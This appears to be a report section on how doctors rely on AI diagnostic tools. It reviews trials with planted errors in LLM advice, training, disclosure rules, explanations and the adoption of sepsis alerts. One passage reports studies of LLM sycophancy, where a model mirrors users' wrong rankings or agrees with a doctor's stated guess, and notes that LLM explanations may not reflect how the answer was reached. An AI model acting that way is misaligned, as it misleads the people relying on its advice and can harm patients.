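The error rate was also unusual, because a hospital would soon stop using a tool that gave wrong advice in half of all cases. Repeated errors gave the doctors several chances to become suspicious, so doctors who see one error in fifty cases might miss a larger share of the errors. But following a tool is much more reasonable when it is nearly always right, and these doctors had no reason to expect so many errors.

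The three trials show that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. None of the trials had an untrained group, so employers can't tell from them whether training made the doctors less vulnerable. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points to these errors, or they might have lost 30.

### A warning on each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, tried to keep trained doctors from relying too much on AI advice while they were making decisions. All 72 doctors could open ChatGPT's advice, which contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical test sets, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation.

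The trial's registration, copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, gives the rules for the colours. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's overall accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that it is 100%.

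For example, if ChatGPT's overall accuracy were 80%, an average rating of 70% would produce a red light and an average rating of 95% would produce an orange light. Doctors also see a standard safety warning when the light is green.

The 7.6-point gain is promising, although its confidence interval extends down to 1.4 points. The two trials used different models and compared different groups, so their results don't show that the warning recovers half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial.

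After a course, doctors have to remember what they learned, notice that it applies to their patient and act on it, while a doctor who sees a red light only has to act. The light can also flag errors that follow no pattern anyone could have taught. With a warning like this, users don't need to encounter errors and learn where they occur (premises 2 and 3 of the argument for a transition period), but they still have to change their decisions (premise 4).

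The disadvantage is that doctors may learn nothing that would help them when the warnings are off. They also have to judge how far to trust the traffic light, which is the original problem again with a second tool. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a wrong recommendation could get a green light, and the doctor might check it less carefully than if there had been no light. Shared mistakes are a particular concern because GPT-5.1 both wrote the advice and supplied one of the three ratings. The researchers also inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ones ChatGPT makes by itself.

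A red light would also be less likely to mark an error in a hospital than it was in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark an error. When only 5% are wrong, the figure drops to 30%. Doctors would then see more than two false alarms for each real one, and might start to ignore the red lights.

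Everyone in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the colours, so Qazi and colleagues can't tell which helped. This matters for training because a teacher could put the accuracy figure, which is the same for every case, on a slide but could not teach the colours in advance. Testing the two separately would take two more groups of doctors, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown only the colours.

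The doctors could also have scored higher on average by becoming more sceptical of all the advice rather than more selective. Earlier evidence on case-by-case guidance is mixed. The live recommendations that Mozannar and colleagues tested seemed to help people find traffic lights in photographs, but not answer quiz questions.

### Consultants given a short overview

One large experiment did randomize a form of training. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering, meaning how to word requests to the model. *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026.

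Some consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 handles well, such as developing ideas for a new product. With GPT-4, they completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers chose another task, a business case, because GPT-4's answers would mislead people on it. To solve it, consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with information from interviews.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved the business case. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment. One of these two groups had the overview, and it did at least 13.9 points worse than the consultants without AI. If it was the group at 70.6%, the overview recovered less than half of the 24.5 points that consultants would otherwise have lost, and if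 it was the group at 60.0%, the overview added more than ten points to the loss.

The overview didn't protect them, perhaps because it was about writing better prompts. Better prompts improve answers on tasks the model can do, but learning to write them doesn't necessarily teach someone to recognize tasks it can't do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a course that concentrates on the model's failures.

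Such a course would still face the problem that Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the "jagged frontier" of AI. A model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks equally difficult to a person, even within the same project. The consultants were experts working in their own field, and they still relied on GPT-4 too much. Given a general rule such as "be careful with difficult tasks", they still would not have known which task to worry about.

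The business case alone also can't measure appropriate reliance. A consultant who refused to use GPT-4 at all wouldn't have been misled, but would have missed the gains on the 18 other tasks. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones might solve this case, so the size of the loss is out of date.

### Experiments with AI-literacy lessons

Recent studies outside professional practice have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how school students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task. The paper also cites a 2025 preprint that, according to its title, found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

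Medical students are a closer match to the doctors in Lahore. In a pilot exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. According to the paper, researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias at this stage of medical training.

A course may also change the advice the AI gives. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who had to rank items correctly with help from an LLM. LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. When participants' mistakes influenced the model's answers, both the advice and the participants' final rankings got worse. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice and made the model less likely to mirror wrong rankings directly,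 but users' mistakes still influenced its answers.

A doctor could cause the same problem by typing "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" If the model agrees, the doctor may treat its answer as a second opinion even though it partly repeats the doctor's own. Training in how to ask could prevent some of these errors, so that no one has to detect them. The Lahore trials with inserted errors could not have shown this benefit, because the researchers had prepared all the advice in advance.

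Researchers could test the effect of a general course on doctors with little extra effort. They could recruit doctors with no AI training and randomly assign half to take the course before the test and half afterwards. Each doctor would write down a diagnosis before seeing AI advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers could then compare how often trained and untrained doctors switch from a wrong diagnosis to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct diagnosis when the advice is wrong.

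Such a trial would need about 60 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gain from training, judging by the margin of error in the trial with 44 doctors. Qazi and colleagues have already recruited more than that. With another group of 30, they could also test whether the same hours would be better spent practising on the tool's errors.

### The AI-literacy duty in the European Union

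Employers in the European Union have a legal reason to offer training, whatever the trials show. Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", such as hospitals, which use them in their work. The original version, as quoted by Agent Liability EU, required both groups to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff.

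The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

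The lawmakers wrote that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organization and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. Critics could reply that an employer can now comply by offering a course that nobody learns from. But the old wording would also have been hard to apply to reliance, because nobody has established what level of general AI literacy is "sufficient" for a doctor to catch a tool's mistakes. The 20-hour course in Lahore was also longer than many hospitals could give all their staff.

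Article 4 can make employers provide some instruction, which may teach staff to write better prompts and to expect errors. The evidence does not support treating that instruction as a safeguard against wrong advice. Article 4 also does not require anyone to measure whether doctors rely on their tools appropriately, so a hospital could comply fully without knowing whether they do.

The duty leaves room for more useful training. Employers must take into account what their staff already know and the context in which they will use the AI system, so a hospital could count practice with its own tool's errors towards compliance. The amendments also require the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which could include this kind of training and a test on cases where the tool is wrong.

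## Information about the system: documentation, accuracy figures and explanations

An employer can also tell staff directly how a tool works and where it fails, if someone has already found the failures. Different kinds of information are relevant to different decisions. The examples in the table describe an imaginary tool that looks for nodules (small lumps) on lung scans.

| Information | Example | Decision it could improve |
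|---|---|---|
| Facts about the tool as a whole: purpose, training data, known failures | "Trained on adults only. Often misses nodules next to blood vessels." | Whether to use the tool for this patient, and what to check by hand |
| Measured accuracy, overall and by patient group | "Finds 95% of large nodules and 70% of small ones." | Whom to believe when user and tool disagree about a case of this type |
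| Explanation of a single output | "Rated malignant because of its irregular edge." | Whether this particular output is wrong |

Doctors can misuse an accurate tool if they don't know what it is for. The Dutch tool INFLUENCE was designed to estimate the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of misuse because people have used it to choose initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. Documentation stating which patients the tool was intended for could have prevented this.

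Accuracy figures and explanations can both raise trust, but for different reasons. Kelly's 2026 essay, *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, separates trust based on outputs a clinician can interpret from trust based on evidence that the tool works. Kelly argues that explanations get clinicians to engage with a tool, while evidence of accuracy should decide whether a hospital deploys it. A doctor may find a tool's reasons convincing even if the tool is often wrong.

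### What clinicians ask for

Researchers at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI tool's predictions about prostate cancer (Cai, Winter and colleagues, *Hello AI*, 2019). Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the tool's known strengths and limitations, what its developers had optimized it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers too severely. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can discount a high grade from that colleague, and could do the same with a tool.

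Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024. The clinicians similarly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. To judge this, they needed to know where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out.

They were less satisfied with the accuracy figures that developers usually report, particularly the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. A doctor cannot learn from the AUC how many patients the tool will miss, or what to do about a patient with a risk score of 30%. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad if it struck the wrong balance between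 missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) is a second analysis of the same 16 interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Clinicians cared most about how to interpret an output and act on it, including how much weight to give it relative to their own judgement, while the AI experts emphasised performance metrics and technical characteristics more. One expert suspected that most doctors think an AUC applies equally to all patients, when a model may predict well for some groups and badly for others.

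Clinicians and experts also disagreed about using a tool on patients it wasn't designed for. The experts thought it safest for the software to block such predictions, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One said that for an unusually fit 80-year-old they would enter an age of 70 to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This may be good clinical sense, but the developers would have measured the tool's accuracy using patients' real ages, so the doctor has no figure for how far to trust the answer.

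This is evidence of what clinicians want, but neither paper tested whether the information improves their decisions. The clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would read it. They expected people to skip or forget disclaimers, and many said they had too little time to read about a model. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most.

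The wider literature has the same limitation. A hospital can learn from it what its doctors would like to know, but not whether knowing it would help them reject a wrong output. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, 16 of them qualitative, and identified transparency and training as two of eight themes that matter for trust. Interviews in *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Darvish, Holst and Bick, 2024) also suggest that doctors' trust depends partly on how understandable they find a system.

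In the Dutch reanalysis, Mingels and colleagues criticize the assumption behind the original interviews that more and better information would lead to safe use. They argue that trust also depends on whether the tool seems relevant and fits existing practice, and whether the institution supports its staff. They may be right about trust, but a well-placed fact about a tool's failures could still improve reliance. Only an experiment could show whether it does.

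### The Model Facts label

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), developers at Duke University, proposed a short label of essential facts about a model in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts*. It would tell front-line clinicians how and when to use the model's output, and when not to. They borrowed the idea from the drug facts box, a brief summary of a medicine's benefits and risks. The label has sections on how the model works, its validation and performance, directions for use, and warnings.

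A short label has to leave things out. In the American College of Radiology's *AI Transparency*, the team behind the label says some physicians wanted more information than would fit on it, so the team wrote an instruction manual for its models that predict mortality. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation has since published a much more detailed template, *Model Facts* (2025), with fields for how the hospital will monitor the model's fairness, when it will update the model, who paid for its development and who tested it externally. A hospital's AI committee needs to know these things, but most of them would not help a doctor at the bedside.

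Clinicians seem to like the label, with reservations. Mingels and colleagues showed their participants three documents describing the same model: a Model Facts label, a Model Card (a similar summary that Google devised mainly for developers) and a checklist for reporting AI models in scientific papers. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but they wanted the label to include several facts from the checklist, such as the number of patients in the training data and the reasons for excluding others. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, which may have influenced their preferences.

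*Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* reports a similar exercise with a prototype label and 46 clinicians and other stakeholders at an academic medical centre. They said they needed to know, among other things, who had developed the model and how, and whether it had been peer reviewed.

There is much less evidence on whether clinicians understand such documents. In one workshop, 24 people from different healthcare roles understood on average 65% of the documentation for a model that predicts sepsis. Jargon, unexplained abbreviations and dense tables were among the obstacles. Mingels and colleagues report that participants failed to understand the Model Facts label and the table of performance and validation results, among other parts.

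None of these studies observed whether doctors read the label at work or changed their decisions because of it. Lisa Schwartz and colleagues tested the drug facts box more rigorously, in two randomized trials published in 2009. A comparable trial of Model Facts could give the label to a random half of a tool's users. If the label works, those users should overrule the tool more often for the patients the label warns about, and as rarely as before for everyone else.

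### What the law requires developers to disclose

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers much of what the Dutch clinicians asked for. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for specific groups of people and information about the training data. They must be understandable to the organization that deploys the system, such as a hospital, which must then pass the relevant parts to its radiologists.

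The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, the set of amendments that also weakened the AI-literacy duty, postponed it from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. EU device law already requires makers of medical devices to supply instructions for use.

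A US rule aims to put the information in front of clinicians. Since January 2025, it has required companies that want federal certification for their electronic health record software to let users look up 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's intended use, warnings about uses outside its scope, the data behind it and the results of tests for validity and fairness. If a hospital adds a tool from another company, the software must have a place to record these attributes, but the rule doesn't require the other company to fill them in.

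In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider deregulation of health software. If record systems stop displaying the attributes, hospitals that want them will have to require them in their contracts.

### Turning accuracy figures into advice

Even clinicians who receive accuracy figures may not know how to use them. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google's team discovered this while preparing training materials for its prostate cancer tool. Pathologists could not work out from standard metrics when to follow the tool, partly because they didn't know how often they made mistakes themselves on each type of case.

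To decide when to overrule a tool, professionals need to know their own accuracy on each type of case as well as the tool's. Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases and a clinician working alone is right in 75. According to the documentation, the tool gets 75 of the 80 ordinary cases right, but only 10 of the 20 difficult ones. If the clinician alone would get 15 of the difficult cases right, overruling the tool on those and following it on the rest gives 90 correct decisions. If the clinician would also get only 10 of them right, overruling the tool gains nothing and the total stays at 85.

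Google's team therefore compared the model's errors with those of general pathologists, grade by grade. The model was especially useful for telling the mildest group of cancers (grade group 1) from the next (grade group 2), where it could keep pathologists from grading too severely. So the training materials advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the tool's suggestion carefully if it was group 1.

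This advice starts from the pathologist's own first impression, so they can tell at once whether it applies. Twenty pathologists received the materials as a slide deck before an eight-week study of the tool, and a short reminder each week during it. In their feedback afterwards, they identified this advice as the most useful part. They graded more accurately and faster with the tool than without it, but since all of them had the materials, the study can't show whether the materials contributed.

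Sometimes nobody has the figures that clinicians ask for. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performed on kinds of tissue that they find difficult. The team couldn't tell them at first, because its data recorded the grade of each cancer but not these subtypes. Labelling the subtypes was expensive, and the team did it only when the model stopped improving and the labels seemed likely to help. A hospital that asks a supplier for accuracy by patient group may also find that the figures don't exist.

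Figures for small groups are also uncertain. If a tool is right for 900 of 1,000 test patients, its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. If 20 of those patients were children and the tool was right for 18 of them, its measured accuracy for children is also 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. A label that gives only the percentages does not show this difference in uncertainty.

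A tool can also state its confidence in each output, so users don't have to remember which groups it handles badly. Kelly argues that developers should show that this confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. There is little evidence on whether doctors use such signals well. Doctors in the third Lahore trial scored higher with an accuracy figure and a colour-coded warning, but they saw both together, so the trial did not measure the effect of either one alone.

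### Explanations of single outputs

An explanation can help users reject a wrong output only if it looks less convincing than the explanation for a correct output, and only if users notice the difference. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

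Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have caught the error.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
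| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the lost points. The models and heatmaps are now old, but the result is still relevant to how people read explanations. Most clinicians apparently did not treat a strange heatmap as a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

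Experiments in other fields also give little reason to think explanations help much. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found no significant evidence that explanations or stated confidence improved how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice no more often than people who didn't. These results are averages, so some explanations may still help, and experts may benefit more from them than online participants do.

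Today's LLMs explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap but not necessarily easier to judge. An LLM can argue plausibly for a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one, and its argument may not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check the claims in the explanation and reject the advice if, for example, it cites a fever the patient never had. But checking those claims won't show the doctor that the LLM left out the decisive symptom.

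### Twenty radiologists, two tutorials and seven scans

A Dutch study, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), combined information before first use with explanations during use, and recorded understanding, trust and decisions separately. The 20 participants, 17 specialists and three residents from seven hospitals, looked for lung nodules on CT scans with the help of an AI tool.

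All the radiologists first took a tutorial on the tool's capabilities and common errors. Three example scans showed obvious cancers, false marks and missed nodules. Half the radiologists took an informative version, in which they only read the material. The other half took a reflective version, which added four questions about what the tool could do and gave feedback on their answers.

The radiologists then assessed seven more scans, first alone and then with the tool's output. For each scan they reported the nodules they found, the probability of cancer and when the patient should have a follow-up. The tool's output marked nodules and rated each as benign or malignant, with a confidence level. Half of the radiologists saw only this output, and the other half also saw an explanation listing each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location. Combining the two tutorials with the two kinds of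 output gave four groups of five radiologists.

Radiologists understood the tool better after a tutorial. Their average score on 11 questions about what it could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6. Scores rose significantly with both tutorials, and the reflective one was not significantly better. Every group had a tutorial, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions a second time. Working through the seven scans with the tool did not measurably improve their understanding. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn little about a tool's errors from brief use when nobody tells them the right answer.

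Neither tutorial significantly changed trust, but trust fell during the seven scans among radiologists who saw explanations (P = 0.02), while the others showed no significant change. Some radiologists had noticed that the tool gave different cancer ratings to nodules with similar descriptions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the drop may have been appropriate, because the model may really have been inconsistent.

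However, two expert radiologists had written the explanations by hand, and the participants believed that the AI had produced them. Two nodules with the same description may have differed in a way that the model detected but the description left out. The participants' doubts were reasonable given what they saw, but the fall in trust is weak evidence that they had found a real flaw in the model.

The tool's stated confidence could also mislead. When it rated a nodule malignant with "high" confidence, the stated probability of malignancy was 38%, compared with 25% for "low" confidence. For benign ratings, the corresponding figures were over 99% and 94%. A radiologist who saw "malignant" next to a graph showing high confidence might easily have thought that cancer was more likely than not. Participants found the percentages difficult to interpret, and Ewals and colleagues suggest that a graph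 alone might work better, but this would remove the only indication that "high" confidence in a malignant rating meant a 38% probability.

After seeing the tool's output, radiologists changed some of their assessments:

| Assessment | Changed, out of 140 | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | More nodules (23) |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | Higher (24) |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Earlier (8) |

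The number of changes did not differ significantly between the tutorials or between the kinds of output, so radiologists whose trust had fallen did not measurably use the tool less. With only 20 people, the study could miss all but large differences. The researchers had designed it to detect a difference as large as 30% of assessments changed in one group and 10% in another.

The researchers did not see better understanding change radiologists' behaviour, but the study could not test that link properly. Radiologists used the tool only after a tutorial, and the two tutorials taught them about equally well. A proper test would have needed a group that used the tool without any tutorial.

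Radiologists' follow-up advice was correct in 94 of the 140 assessments before they saw the tool's output and in 100 afterwards, with seven corrections and one new mistake. Confidence rose much more often than accuracy. In 75 assessments, radiologists became more confident about the nodules they had reported, although they changed the number of nodules in only 27. A second opinion can justify some extra confidence, but the tool had marked at least one false nodule on four of the seven scans.

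Every patient in the study had lung cancer, so a tool that made radiologists more suspicious could do little harm. In an ordinary clinic, where most nodules are benign, the same suspicion could send healthy people for unnecessary scans. Ewals and colleagues did not analyse how radiologists responded to the tool's false marks. The tutorial had warned about this error, so those responses were the best available test of whether radiologists could apply the warning.

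## Rejection of new tools in hospitals, and staged introduction

The Dutch radiologists had agreed to look at the AI tool's output on every scan, but hospital staff can often ignore a tool altogether. If they do, neither practice nor information will help them rely on it appropriately. Staff sometimes reject a tool because it is bad, though managers may blame resistance to change.

*Reasoned refusal* means not using a tool because its output is inaccurate or comes too late, or because it adds more work than it saves. *Algorithm aversion* means abandoning a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even though it does better than the alternative. A hospital needs to know which it is facing, because training might win back staff who gave up on a good tool too early but would do harm if it persuaded staff to follow a bad one.

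Staff had good reasons to ignore the Epic Sepsis Model, which many health systems use to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it was limited to data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from signs that a doctor already suspected something. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Workload and the number of alerts also contributed, so the 13% doesn't prove that staff had judged the model correctly.

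### Algorithm aversion in the laboratory

To demonstrate algorithm aversion, researchers have to show that the tool would have outperformed the people who abandoned it, which is easier in a laboratory than in a hospital. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model was. Everyone then chose whether their earnings would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

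Human forecasts had 15% to 97% more error than the model's, depending on the experiment. Participants who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

These participants made worse choices after gaining experience with the model, which fits poorly with the idea of a transition period. But forecasts of this kind are nearly always off by some amount, so participants saw errors constantly. A doctor whose tool gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time would see far fewer errors.

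In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tried to reduce people's reluctance to use a model by letting them change its forecasts. In one experiment, participants predicted students' percentile ranks on a maths test. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. People who could modify the forecasts also performed better, because more of them used the model.

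In another experiment in *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, about 70% of participants chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 points. Roughly as many chose it when they could adjust them by 10 points, compared with just under half of those who could not adjust them. A 2-point change cannot fix a forecast that is 20 points off, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result more than a chance to correct errors. A hospital could increase the use of a good tool by letting staff adjust its output slightly, but this would presumably increase the use of a bad tool just as well.

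Later experiments support a narrower version of the first finding. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol found in 2017 that people did not generally prefer human advice to automated advice, but that bad advice made them less willing to use an automated adviser than a human one. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Together these results suggest that aversion is mostly a reaction to errors rather than a general dislike of algorithms. Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the test of adjustable forecasts in 2023 and mostly confirmed that people use forecasts more when they can adjust them, but also reported problems with reproducibility. None of these experiments involved clinicians treating patients.

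### TREWS at five hospitals

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022) reports that most hospital staff responded to the TREWS sepsis alert. TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) puts an icon next to a patient's name in the electronic record. Clinicians can open it, see what triggered the alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. The icon doesn't interrupt them, and they don't have to respond.

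Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. Users of earlier decision support systems typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so recording a judgement did not always mean agreeing with the tool. They could apparently tell many of the correct alerts from the false ones. Henry and colleagues later applied criteria to the patients' records to decide who had had sepsis. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients who met the criteria, and the published counts imply about 25% for the others.

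However, the criteria for sepsis depend partly on whether clinicians ordered tests or treatment for a suspected infection. A clinician who confirms an alert is likely to place such orders, which makes the patient more likely to meet the criteria. The true gap between the two rates may therefore be smaller.

The overall confirmation rate would be a poor target for managers. About a quarter of the flagged patients met the criteria for sepsis, so a clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right about three times in four while missing every case.

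Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alert went unanswered or was dismissed. Part of this difference may arise because clear cases of sepsis prompt both quick confirmation and quick treatment, and Henry and colleagues could adjust only for recorded aspects of a patient's condition. They also did not measure unnecessary antibiotic use, the harm that over-reliance on a sepsis alert would cause.

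Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were 22% more likely to evaluate a new alert in time (95% confidence interval 19% to 26%). They were also less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who did have sepsis. They may have learned from experience to take the alerts seriously. But clinicians who liked TREWS from the start would also have used it more, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers have a financial interest in Bayesian Health, which holds a licence for the technology.

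### What the TREWS users said

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital that had used TREWS in all its medical and surgical units for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model, but they did not see this as an obstacle to using it. Some wrongly thought it simply checked readings against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done.

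The clinicians also trusted TREWS because they had watched it respond to different kinds of patient and because colleagues or heads of department had recommended it. Many had seen how its developers tested it. They valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alert's sensitivity for their own patients. Similar control made forecasters more willing to use a model, but here clinicians could also fix real problems.

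The same clinicians had disliked the previous alert for good reasons. It often gave false alarms and repeated itself after they had already made a diagnosis. One doctor found it "irritating" that the alert told staff to reorder a blood test every time they opened the patient's record. If the clinicians had simply been averse to algorithms, they would probably have rejected TREWS as well.

Clinicians were reluctant to act on warnings they could not check at the bedside, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. The change probably made the alerts easier to accept, but the hospital gave up some of the earliest warnings. When the researchers asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would have to see patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

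### Sepsis Watch at Duke

At Duke University Hospital, a tool called Sepsis Watch estimated each emergency patient's risk of sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team monitored the results remotely, read the record of anyone at high risk and called the emergency physician. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians, starting four months after the launch.

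The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more as its predictions proved right. Some had seen patients it flagged in the emergency department later arrive on their own unit. The project team also gave them data on the programme's success.

The physicians were less impressed. One said they could bet on getting a call an hour after ordering blood cultures, when they were already considering an infection. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Physicians also complained that the calls interrupted them at random moments and often gave them no new information. These complaints concerned timing, accuracy and workload, so more confidence in AI would not have resolved them. Duke instead changed the procedure so that nurses no longer had to call when a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

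Seeing the tool perform is only one possible reason for the nurses' greater trust. They had received extensive training in person, while the physicians had heard about the programme in faculty meetings and by email. The programme also gave the nurses an interesting new role, while for the physicians it meant receiving phone calls. In addition, 4 of the 15 interviewees had helped design the programme.

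Several physicians asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed but Sepsis Watch had caught. Sandhu and colleagues expect this feedback to build trust, and it probably would. To calibrate their trust, physicians would also need to hear about cases of sepsis that they had caught but the tool had missed.

### Radiologists who investigated disagreements

Users don't learn what to do when a tool contradicts them just by watching it perform. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina did fieldwork on this problem at a major American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Radiologists in three departments used AI tools to look for breast cancer or lung cancer, or to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgement without giving a reason, which left the radiologists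 less certain.

Only the lung radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. When the tool disagreed with them, they tried to work out what it might have responded to and compared this with their own reading. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and generally kept their own view.

The lung radiologists' willingness to use the tool thus depended more on how they handled disagreements with it than on endorsement from colleagues. The study did not establish whether their diagnoses were more accurate. Investigating disagreements takes time, and a radiologist with a long list of scans may reasonably skip it if the tool has seldom been right.

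### A chart summary that doctors opened less each month

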